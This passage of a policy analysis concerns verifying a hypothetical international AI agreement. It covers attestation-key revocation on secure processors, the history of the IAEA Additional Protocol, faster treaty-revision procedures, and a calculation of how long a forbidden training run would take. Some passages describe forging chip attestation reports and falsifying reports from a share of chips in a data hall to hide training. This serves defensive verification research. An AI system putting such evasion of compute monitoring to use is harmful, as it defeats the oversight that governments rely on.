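It is less clear how an honest owner recovers a machine whose key has leaked. Elod, who raised the danger of second-hand processors on Intel's forum, also asked what the official procedure was, how long it took and whether it needed a full TCB recovery. The question had no public reply as of November 2025. Intel's registration service admits multi-processor machines both at first and after a TCB recovery. According to its documentation, the service checks that each platform is genuine and "non-revoked", which suggests that a revoked machine cannot simply register again. A factory reset gives a server a new identifier and might let it register again if the reset also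 replaced the stolen key, but the owner would then have to prevent a second theft.

As with Intel's processors, new firmware does not help AMD's once an attacker has the secret behind the attestation key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, describes how researchers used software alone to extract that secret from one generation of server chips. The secret was enough to forge reports for any firmware version. AMD has patched the flaw they used, but if a prover had extracted a chip's secret before the patch, the verifier would have to reject that chip at every firmware version.

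A verifier can stop trusting a processor before its maker revokes anything. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that revocation by the maker starts with a report to the maker and may then take time. It proposes that an organisation issue its own certificates for the processors it controls. These are much like Intel's draft ownership statements, except that they can be revoked. Verifiers accept an attestation only if the processor has valid certificates from both the organisation and the maker. When the organisation sells a machine or suspects an attack on it, the organisation adds the processor's certificate to its own revocation list.

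For an AI agreement, the inspectorate could run such a system and issue certificates that last a few weeks, renewing them only while its seals and measurements gave no reason for doubt. Proposals for expiring operating licences use a similar idea to control whether an AI chip can run at all. The inspectorate's certificates would affect only whether it accepted the chip's reports, but it could withdraw them without asking a company that answers to one of the parties. A national court might still forbid the chip's maker to revoke a key, as one did with DigiCert, but the inspectorate would already have stopped accepting that key.

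## Renegotiating inspection rights: the Additional Protocol

A gap in the IAEA's legal authority helped Iraq hide its weapons programme, and no patch, new chip or new key could have closed it. Negotiating wider inspection rights took nearly six years, and one state after another has accepted them since.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its three declared nuclear facilities (two research reactors and a fuel laboratory) at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. They found that Iraq had separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested equipment for enriching it in other buildings on the same site, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history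 based largely on IAEA records. Some of this work went on "virtually next door" to a reactor that the IAEA inspected (Hirsch, 2004, *The IAEA Additional Protocol*).

Iraq had also built larger plants elsewhere in the country. Before the war, outsiders estimated that it would need at least four or five years to produce enough material for a bomb. David Kay, an IAEA official, later told the US Senate that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months away.

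The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declared material was where Iraq said it was, which made the declarations correct, but had hardly checked whether the declarations were complete. On routine visits they could go only to "strategic points", places inside the declared facilities that the agency and the state had agreed on in advance.

Iraq broke its agreement, but the agreement did not even require it to report some important parts of the programme:

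- It produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate at home. Full reporting began only once uranium was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.
- Its workshops for centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material, so they fell outside the agreement.
- It had three large plants under construction. A state had to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.
- It imported specialised equipment, and the exporting countries had no duty to tell the IAEA.

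The agreement did allow special inspections, which could go beyond the usual places if the agency judged its information inadequate, but the agency had almost never used this power. Before the war, at least one government suspected Tarmiya, an enrichment site. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about the site would have helped, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. They blame both the text of the agreement and the agency's cautious use of it. The agency could change its practices much sooner than the text.

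### Repairs under existing authority

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called for stronger inspections as soon as the Iraqi programme came to light. The agency's staff started with measures that existing agreements arguably already allowed. These required the support of the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that set the agency's policy, but not a new treaty with every country.

The quickest repair was a rule on reporting new plants, which took about three months to agree on. In November 1991 the secretariat proposed that states report a plant when they decided to build it, and in February 1992 the Board called on them to do so. States were also to supply full design information at least 180 days before construction began. The agency still had to amend its detailed arrangements with each state.

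At the same meeting the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, though it expected them only on "rare occasions". It did not mention information from national intelligence services, which the secretariat had wanted to use. Germany and Belgium complained about the omission.

Trade reports met more resistance. In January 1992 the secretariat proposed that states report what nuclear material and sensitive equipment they produced and traded, and that inspectors check the reports. Governments objected to the cost and doubted that the checks would work. A year later the Board instead accepted a voluntary scheme with no routine verification. By late 1999, 52 states had taken part, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1999).

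The most useful new technique was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for traces of nuclear material, down to single particles. These traces show what work has gone on nearby. The agency first used the technique in Iraq. In 1995 the Board accepted its use wherever inspectors already had access, and the agency's own laboratory for the samples became fully operational in 1996.

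### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea was an early test of these powers. Its safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Samples from its reprocessing plant, where workers extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, suggested that there had been several batches. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two structures near the plant that appeared to be disguised stores for radioactive waste. Analysing the waste would have helped the agency estimate how much plutonium the country had really made.

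North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military. Blix formally requested a special inspection. The agency had carried out only one before, in Romania, at the government's own request. When North Korea refused again, the Board demanded that it comply, and North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which could not get the inspectors in either. Talks with the United States eventually produced a freeze on the main nuclear facilities under IAEA supervision.

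Rosenthal and colleagues count this as a success for the agency because it detected and reported the false declaration. That is fair, and it shows how much inspectors could do under the old agreement once they looked for undeclared material. But it failed as re-verification, since the IAEA Bulletin still described the difficulties in verifying North Korea's first declaration as unresolved at the end of 1999.

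The case also showed that special inspections were so rare that asking for one amounted to an accusation. Hirsch explains that the drafters of the Additional Protocol chose the term "complementary access" to make visits outside the usual places seem less confrontational.

### From Programme 93+2 to a model text

At the end of 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, so called because it had two years to produce proposals. Its staff worked out the cost of new measures, examined their legal basis and tested environmental sampling with volunteer states.

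In May 1995 the secretariat divided the results into two groups. Part 1 covered measures it could introduce under existing agreements, such as sampling at places already open to inspectors. Part 2 covered measures that needed new consent, such as access to a state's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste stores. The Board let the secretariat go ahead with Part 1 that June, so the agency could use sampling without waiting for the argument over Part 2 to end.

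Part 2 became a draft protocol in November 1995. After two revisions and a 12-hour debate, the Board handed the text to a committee open to all member states, which met from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes the short negotiation to the secretariat's nearly complete draft. But that draft came out of years of discussion. Blix had reported Iraq's violation to the Board in August 1991, so devising this fix took five years and nine months.

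States removed or weakened several proposals. An early version would have required them to describe commercial, industrial and military activities near nuclear sites, but the secretariat dropped this within three months. The United States wanted reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and other uses, but did not get them. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. The secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for access to such companies. Rosenthal and colleagues see a risk in that assurance, because the agency had treated special inspections as exceptional and then let them fall out of use.

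Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, which had large civilian nuclear industries, also resisted American efforts to strengthen the text because they thought it unfair that it would not bind the United States. According to Hirsch, President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the measures in the United States as far as its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed.

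At the meeting that approved the text, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty said which parts they would accept. The United States accepted everything except where national security was directly at stake. Britain and France offered to apply the measures to activities involving states without nuclear weapons. Russia and China made similar offers but would not give inspectors the new access. In the second volume of the same history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) judge that the Board could not have reached consensus without these promises.

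### What the protocol added

The protocol expanded what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The table compares it with the repairs that needed no new agreement.

| What Iraq had been able to hide | Repair under existing agreements | Further repair under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Work in undeclared buildings on a declared site | Environmental samples from places inspectors could already visit | A description of every building on the site, and access to all of them |
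| Plants under construction | Notice when the state decides to build | General plans for the next ten years |
| Uranium ore | Voluntary reports of trade in nuclear material | Declaration of mines and mills, and access to them |
| Factories for centrifuge parts | None that required a declaration | Declaration of specified manufacturing, and access to the factories |
| Imported equipment | Voluntary reports by exporters | Compulsory reports by exporters that have a protocol |
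| Secret sites elsewhere | A special inspection | Environmental sampling at places the agency names, under certain conditions |

Inspectors normally give a day's notice. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, note that two hours can be enough for some visits at declared facilities, and that the agency can give less in exceptional circumstances. States must also grant inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that a state cannot delay a visit by holding up a visa.

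The agency can visit an undeclared place to take environmental samples that could settle a question about the state's declaration, but it first has to give the state a chance to explain. A state that cannot provide access has to make every effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. States can also ask for "managed access", which lets them cover equipment or turn off screens to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion.

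Kerr and Nikitin point out that if a state refuses access altogether, the director general can call for a special inspection, the same procedure North Korea had already defied.

The protocol would probably have exposed the work at Tuwaitha, because inspectors could have walked into the neighbouring buildings. It would have been less likely to reveal the plants elsewhere, because the agency would first have needed a reason to ask about a particular place. Wider declarations make such reasons easier to find. For example, a state that lists its centrifuge workshops has to explain where the centrifuges went.

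The protocol also changed what the IAEA can conclude. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the agency's yearly conclusion for a state with only a comprehensive agreement covers the material the state has declared. If a protocol is in force too, the agency can also conclude that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Whether the IAEA already had the power

The agency might have claimed much of this authority without a new agreement. A comprehensive safeguards agreement gives it the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it. In February 1995 the secretariat set out two interpretations of that obligation.

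Spain supported the broad reading, under which an obligation to find undeclared material implies the powers needed to find it. It cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which says states should interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, and suggested that the Board might simply issue a declaration on how to read the existing agreements. Egypt preferred the narrow reading, under which states had agreed to particular inspection procedures and anything further needed their explicit consent. France, speaking for the European Union, also wanted a new, voluntary commitment for measures that went beyond the agreements.

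The secretariat was cautious because each safeguards agreement was a contract between the agency and a state or group of states, which the agency could not reinterpret alone. A state might choose to let inspectors do more, but it could later change its mind, and the secretariat wanted "something more stable than voluntary permission". The United States supported new authority partly because it avoided a debate about the exact limits of the old powers.

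The secretariat was at first willing to let each state choose the legal form, such as an exchange of letters. The European Union wanted identical, binding terms for every state. A single model text was chosen, which reduced the risk that a state would claim its own version meant something different.

The drawback of this choice was that asking for new powers suggested the IAEA lacked them. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck conclude that the protocol's existence makes it hard, politically if not legally, for the agency to use the same measures in states that have not joined.

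Lawyers still disagree about the IAEA's authority to investigate undeclared material in a state that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law, argues that the record of the 1990s debates supports a narrower view of that authority than the one held by Laura Rockwood, formerly the agency's head safeguards lawyer. But the record also counts against the narrowest view, because in March 1995 the agency's Board agreed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations. The Board's decision left open which buildings inspectors could enter to do so.

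### How long adoption has taken

Approval of the model text changed nothing in a country until that state concluded its own protocol with the agency and brought it into force. The figures come from the IAEA Bulletin, Rosenthal and colleagues, Kerr and Nikitin, and the IAEA's overview of the agreement, *Additional Protocol*.

| Date | States with a protocol in force | Average added per year since the previous date |
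|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 1999 | 8 | 3 (since May 1997) |
| March 2009 | 90 | 9 |
| October 2017 | 129 | 4.5 |
| 31 March 2023 | 141, plus Euratom | 2 |

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs its own safeguards system. By March 2023, another 13 states had signed protocols but had not yet brought them into force. The pace roughly halved between the second and third periods, then halved again, as fewer willing states remained.

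Some of the delay came from ordinary legislative work. A country with a large nuclear industry may need new laws before it can make private companies report to the government or admit foreign inspectors. The United States had led the campaign for the protocol and signed its own in 1998, but the Senate did not approve it until March 2004, and late that year the country still needed legislation before it could ratify. States with little or no nuclear industry had much less to do. Because every state counts equally in the total, the number of protocols is a poor measure of how much nuclear activity inspectors can examine.

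As of March 2009, six non-nuclear-weapon members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with more than one nuclear facility had not adopted an Additional Protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. The treaty does not clearly oblige them to adopt one. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck found wording in the model text that may imply a duty to join, but no government had proposed or debated such a duty.

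The objections that some of these countries raised in the 1990s suggest why they held back. Algeria complained that developing countries would again bear most of the burden. Egypt wanted the rules to apply to every state, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Israel, but the final text let states outside the treaty decide whether to accept any of it. Brazil wanted tighter limits on access and proposed that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one. That condition would have protected early adopters from burdens that their competitors avoided. It would also have kept the eight protocols that were in force at the end of 1999 from taking effect by then.

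Argentina and Brazil also have a joint agency that accounts for their nuclear material, so they may see less need for further checks. None of these objections implies a secret weapons programme. But inspectors still have less access in a state that declines the Protocol on principle, and they cannot easily tell such a state from one that is hiding something.

### Iran's reversals

A state can also withdraw access it has granted, as Iran did after signing a protocol in 2003. Earlier that year, Iran had acknowledged making centrifuge parts at a workshop called Kalaye Electric, which Hirsch gives as an example of the sites that the protocol's wider declarations cover.

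Iran never ratified the protocol, but it began to apply it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015), a fact sheet later updated to 2022, the dates were:

- From 2003 to 2006, Iran applied the protocol, then announced that it would stop.
- In January 2016, it began again on a provisional basis, as part of the JCPOA.
- In February 2021, it stopped for the second time, on its parliament's instructions, after almost three years of American sanctions.

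Between the signing and the second withdrawal, inspectors therefore had the protocol's wider rights for at most about half the time. The second withdrawal also contributed to their loss of continuity of knowledge.

Ratification would have given Iran a stronger reason not to stop applying the protocol, because stopping would have breached a protocol in force. Iran might have stopped anyway. North Korea had a binding agreement and responded to the agency's demands by threatening to leave the underlying treaty.

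A rollback also does more damage here than with firmware, where the verifier can reject reports from the old version. When a state withdraws inspection rights, everybody knows at once, but the verifier has no other way into the buildings. The state also chooses when to withdraw, and may do so to gain bargaining power, in response to sanctions, or because it is about to start work that inspectors would notice.

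### The case for voluntary acceptance

Supporters of the protocol can reply that it has spread so widely because states were free to accept it. Inspectors depend on the host government for visas, records, escorts and entry to private property. They learned a great deal in South Africa, which cooperated before the protocol existed, but little that was new in North Korea, which was under a formal demand from the Board. If the IAEA had announced in 1992 that its old agreements already gave it the new powers, Egypt and others could have disputed every request. Governments that had negotiated the terms and changed their own laws had less reason to obstruct a visit.

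This is a good explanation of why more than 140 states cooperate. It explains less about the states that worry other governments most, since a government with a secret programme has the strongest reason to decline. Some states also accepted under pressure. Rosenthal and colleagues cite an account in which Germany dropped its resistance only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. In 2004 President Bush proposed allowing only states that had signed a protocol to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes, and the G8 group of industrialised countries called for every state to adopt one.

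Although the protocol is voluntary, states that refuse it face some pressure. The IAEA cannot provide the broader assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear activities, but it can provide that assurance for neighbours that have joined. This gives a state that wants foreign reactors or investment a reason to accept. A state that has already decided to build a weapon, or that expects to live under sanctions anyway, loses little by refusing.

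## Treaty procedures that change verification rules faster

The Additional Protocol took nearly six years to negotiate, and then each state had to accept it separately. Most treaty amendments are slow for the same reasons. Governments must agree on a text, adopt or sign it, and then ratify it, which often requires a parliamentary vote and new national laws. A state that fails to ratify either stays under the old rules or, in some treaties, holds up the change for everyone.

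The Chemical Weapons Convention has stricter amendment rules. Under Article XV, a single vote against an amendment defeats it. An amendment that passes takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so any one of those states can keep the old text in force for everyone by not ratifying.

An amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can take effect before every party has ratified it, but it binds only those that have. The parties agreed in 2016 on the Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerants called HFCs, and it took effect on 1 January 2019 (SDG Knowledge Hub, *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*). Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify it in August 2026 (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change*, 2026). The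 Protocol has 198 parties (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026), so 24 were still outside the amendment almost ten years after its adoption.

Four other procedures avoid a new round of ratification because states have consented in advance to a certain kind of change. The table shows how long one use of each procedure took, except for the UN Security Council, which has two examples.

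| Procedure | Example | Start | Legal effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified change to an annex | Nerve agents added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists | Formal proposal, 16 October 2018 | 7 June 2020 | 600 |
| Adjustment | Faster phase-out of refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol | Formal proposal, 14 March 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 427 |
| Standing commission | Seals for inspectors' equipment under New START | Treaty takes effect, 5 February 2011 | 21 September 2012 | At most 594 |
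| Security Council, new powers | Inspections in Iraq | Fighting stops, 28 February 1991 | 3 April 1991 | 34 |
| Security Council, restored measures | Sanctions on Iran | European complaint, 28 August 2025 | End of 27 September 2025 | 30 |

### Simplified changes to technical annexes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1, for the most dangerous chemicals, carries the strictest rules. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, a type of nerve agent. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but novichoks were not on any of the schedules, so the routine checks did not cover them.

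States can change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules without ratification. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, examines each proposal. If the Council recommends a change, the change is "considered approved if no State Party objects to it within 90 days". The early dates below come from Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), and the last three from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex* (2019).

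| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | |
| The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose a change | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| The Executive Council recommends it | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| The conference of all parties adopts it | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| The OPCW notifies the parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
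| The change takes effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

More than seven months passed before anyone made a formal proposal. In April 2018 Guatemala raised the possibility of a change, and Russia suggested that the OPCW's director-general draft one. Kelle says those calling for a draft did not fully understand that a member state had to make the request.

Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect about 360 days after the proposal, so the objection added roughly eight months. One objection cannot defeat a change, but it sends the matter to the next annual conference, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. The Council had also rejected Russia's own proposal, largely because the OPCW's staff found that one of the proposal's five parts did not qualify for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to that rejection, so both proposals went to the conference. The delay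 gave Russia time to revise its text, and the conference adopted the two proposals together, adding most of what Russia wanted to the list.

A change may also take legal effect later within a country. The Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) lists the change as in force for Canada from 5 February 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date, though Canada had helped propose it.

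This procedure covers only administrative and technical matters. Article XV excludes the rules for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another state. Closing a gap in access like the one in Iraq would therefore still require an ordinary amendment. Updated lists can also omit dangerous agents. In August 2020, about two months after the new schedule took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was on none of the lists.

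### Adjustments that bind every party

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of certain substances each country may produce and use. Its parties can tighten the limits by an "adjustment", which is "binding on all Parties". They have to seek consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. A state that loses the vote has to comply or leave the treaty.

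In 2007 the United States proposed ending the use of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, ten years earlier than planned. The State Department, EPA and NOAA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments* dates the proposal to 14 March. The Protocol's secretariat has to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and that year's meeting opened on 17 September, so the proposal came three days before the deadline. If it had come too late, it would probably have waited for the next annual meeting.

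The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a faster phase-out by 21 September 2007, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007). The UN sent the official notice on 14 November, according to its *Proposition de corrections d'ajustements au Protocole susmentionné* (2009). The change took effect six months later, 236 days after adoption. A smaller adjustment in 2018 took 224 days, by the dates in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). Most of the time in both cases was the standard six-month wait, which the parties can shorten when they adopt an adjustment.

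An adjustment can change the limits for substances the treaty already covers, but it cannot add a new substance, which is why HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment. It also does not bind a state that never accepted controls on the substance. The parties added HCFCs by amendment in 1992, and 13 of the 191 parties had still not ratified that amendment by September 2007.

The Protocol's adjustments also concern limits on production and use, not inspections. States may be more willing to risk losing a vote on refrigerants than one on inspections, because money can offset much of the loss. In 2007 several developing countries tied their support to payments from the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps them cover the cost of switching. A government that fears inspectors will learn military secrets is harder to compensate.

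### Standing commissions

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's bases. It also set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. The commission could change the detailed rules in the treaty's protocol if the changes "do not affect substantive rights or obligations", according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010). Changes that did affect those rights or obligations needed the US Senate's consent.

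The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) settled how each side would demonstrate its equipment for recording and playing back missile test data. It took effect on the day it was signed, as did the next five agreements.

One of these dealt with a possible verification break. Inspectors stored their radiation detectors in tamper-proof containers, and if the host could open one unnoticed, it might alter the detector inside. On 21 September 2012, the commission gave inspectors the right to put their own seals on the containers and to bring equipment for checking them. The host still had 30 days to accept or refuse a particular model.

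The commission's discussions were confidential, so the public does not know when either side first raised the problem. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). If the problem first came up under New START, settling it took at most 594 days.

Some questions took longer to settle. Russian inspectors counted the warheads on American Trident II missiles while a cover concealed the details. In February 2014 the commission agreed that the Americans would measure the cover's position during each inspection, and that the result had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure. The agreement refers to a demonstration that the United States gave in February 2005, under an earlier treaty, so the issue was probably at least nine years old.

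A two-member commission also stops working when one member stays away. Inspections under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia called off a commission meeting planned for November 2022 to discuss resuming them, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty allowed a term of ten years and one extension of up to five, so it could not run past February 2026, and inspections did not resume before then.

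A larger commission needs a rule for absent members. START, New START's predecessor, had five parties. Under the *START Treaty JCIC Agreements*, a party that had not signed a commission agreement could accept it by sending a note within 30 days of receiving the text.

Commission agreements that go beyond inspection practice can get stuck in national parliaments. In 1997 an older commission reached agreements on missile defence that needed ratification. According to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Russia's parliament decided in 2000 that START II, a separate treaty on nuclear weapons, could take effect only if the United States ratified those agreements. The United States never ratified them, and START II never took effect.

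### Imposition by the Security Council

The UN Charter obliges all member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can impose inspections on a state that has not agreed to them. It needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States).

The UN Security Council imposed disarmament and inspection terms on Iraq after the Gulf War. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, stated that Iraq "shall unconditionally accept" the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. It also tasked the IAEA with finding and removing anything Iraq could use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April, and the first inspectors arrived in mid-May, about six weeks after the vote.

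This procedure created wider rights of access than any other described here, and did so faster. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council kept it under trade sanctions until it complied. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots in June to stop inspectors from following trucks that carried enrichment equipment, and the Council had to adopt another resolution in August to demand unrestricted access. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

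In Iran's case, the Council had arranged for sanctions to return automatically. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA in July 2015, provided for lifting the UN's earlier sanctions. Normally, any permanent member could have vetoed an attempt to bring them back. But under Resolution 2231, if a party to the JCPOA complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The earlier resolutions would then "apply in the same manner as they applied before".

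France, Germany and the United Kingdom made the complaint on 28 August 2025, before the right to make one was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September the Council voted down a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. A week later, a proposal from Russia and China for a six-month delay got only four votes, and the sanctions returned on schedule.

The 30 days do not include the years Iran had spent moving away from the JCPOA's limits. Russia and China joined Iran in denying that the return of sanctions was valid, so the states best placed to undermine the sanctions had a legal argument for ignoring them. The procedure put pressure on Iran but did not get inspectors into its bombed enrichment sites.

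The procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran also depended on all five permanent members of the Security Council giving up their usual veto in 2015, when they still agreed about Iran. They are unlikely to do the same for a complaint against one of themselves. Without such a waiver, a permanent member can veto any measure against itself, and the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are both permanent members.

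### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none of these procedures for improving inspections. It had no inspectors, no technical annex on verification and no standing commission. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or an ally might have a veto. Members could amend the convention, but an amendment would bind only those that accepted it.

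In September 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures. The need for better checks became clear in 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued a biological weapons programme after joining the convention. Negotiations on a protocol began in January 1995, and the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft in March 2001. It combined declarations, visits to laboratories, investigations of suspected violations and a new organisation to run them.

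On 25 July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not save it. It argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The other governments decided not to continue without the United States, and the talks ended in August without an agreed report. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year, with the convention still lacking inspectors ten years after the experts got their assignment.

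A faster procedure might not have saved the protocol, because members disagreed about whether inspections could work. Laboratories make vaccines and weapons with much the same equipment, so an inspector may not be able to tell which a facility is for. None of the treaty procedures described here would have let members create a whole inspection system over US objections.

Still, the lack of a revision procedure made the negotiators' task harder. They had to agree on everything at once, so anyone who opposed a major part had reason to reject the whole. If the convention had started with even modest inspections and a way to revise them, members could have improved the inspections one change at a time. The Chemical Weapons Convention had both when it took effect in 1997, and its members managed to extend its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019 while Russia and Western governments were accusing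 each other over the Salisbury poisoning.

Governments have since returned to the idea of a permanent body. In November 2024, Kazakhstan (2024) circulated a draft agreement for an International Agency for Biological Security, whose tasks would include ensuring that states carry out the convention. The draft left the location of the agency's headquarters blank.

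## How long an AI agreement could run on a broken check

The faster treaty procedures took between 30 and 600 days. Whether that is too slow for an AI agreement depends on how long a party exploiting a break would need to gain something the agreement was meant to prevent. That time is the tolerable delay, and a recovery is fast enough if the exposure window closes before it ends.

Missing this deadline would be hard to put right. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training already produces many copies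 on different machines. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If a verifier repairs its check a week after the training ends, it can trust new reports again, but the cheater still has the model.

What counts as a gain from cheating depends on the agreement. If the parties have capped the size of training runs, the cheater gains a model that the cap was supposed to rule out. If they mainly want to stop a rival from overtaking them, the cheater gains a lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A secret breach of a joint pause could change who leads in a similar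 time. The gain is easiest to calculate when the agreement caps training.

### The length of a forbidden training run

The time a run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips perform each second:

*T = C / (N × s × u)*

Here *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *s* each chip's peak speed and *u* its utilisation, the fraction of peak speed reached in practice. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100 at a number format common in training, and reaches 40% of it. Then 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to finish a run of 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

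| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 2,894 days | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |

The calculation assumes that the cheater starts on the first day of the break, runs without interruption, and already has the data and a tested method. It also assumes that 100,000 chips work together as efficiently as 10,000, which favours the cheater. Changing the utilisation makes a modest difference. At 50%, the figure Scher and colleagues use in their cost estimates, the 289-day run takes 231 days. The number of chips and the size of the run matter far more because each can vary by a factor of ten or a hundred.

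The slower run could be hidden inside a declared data centre. In the earlier example, a prover falsified the reports from a tenth of the 100,000 chips in a hall. That would free 10,000 chips for the forbidden work while the rest did what the operator had declared.

### How large a run would be dangerous

The figure of 10^26 operations is close to what current models take to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the training of the company's Claude models had progressed (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks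 (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). A commenter there notes that the company's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

A smaller run may therefore be enough to train a model near the frontier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some capable models. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOPs takes 29 days, compared with 289 days for 10^26.

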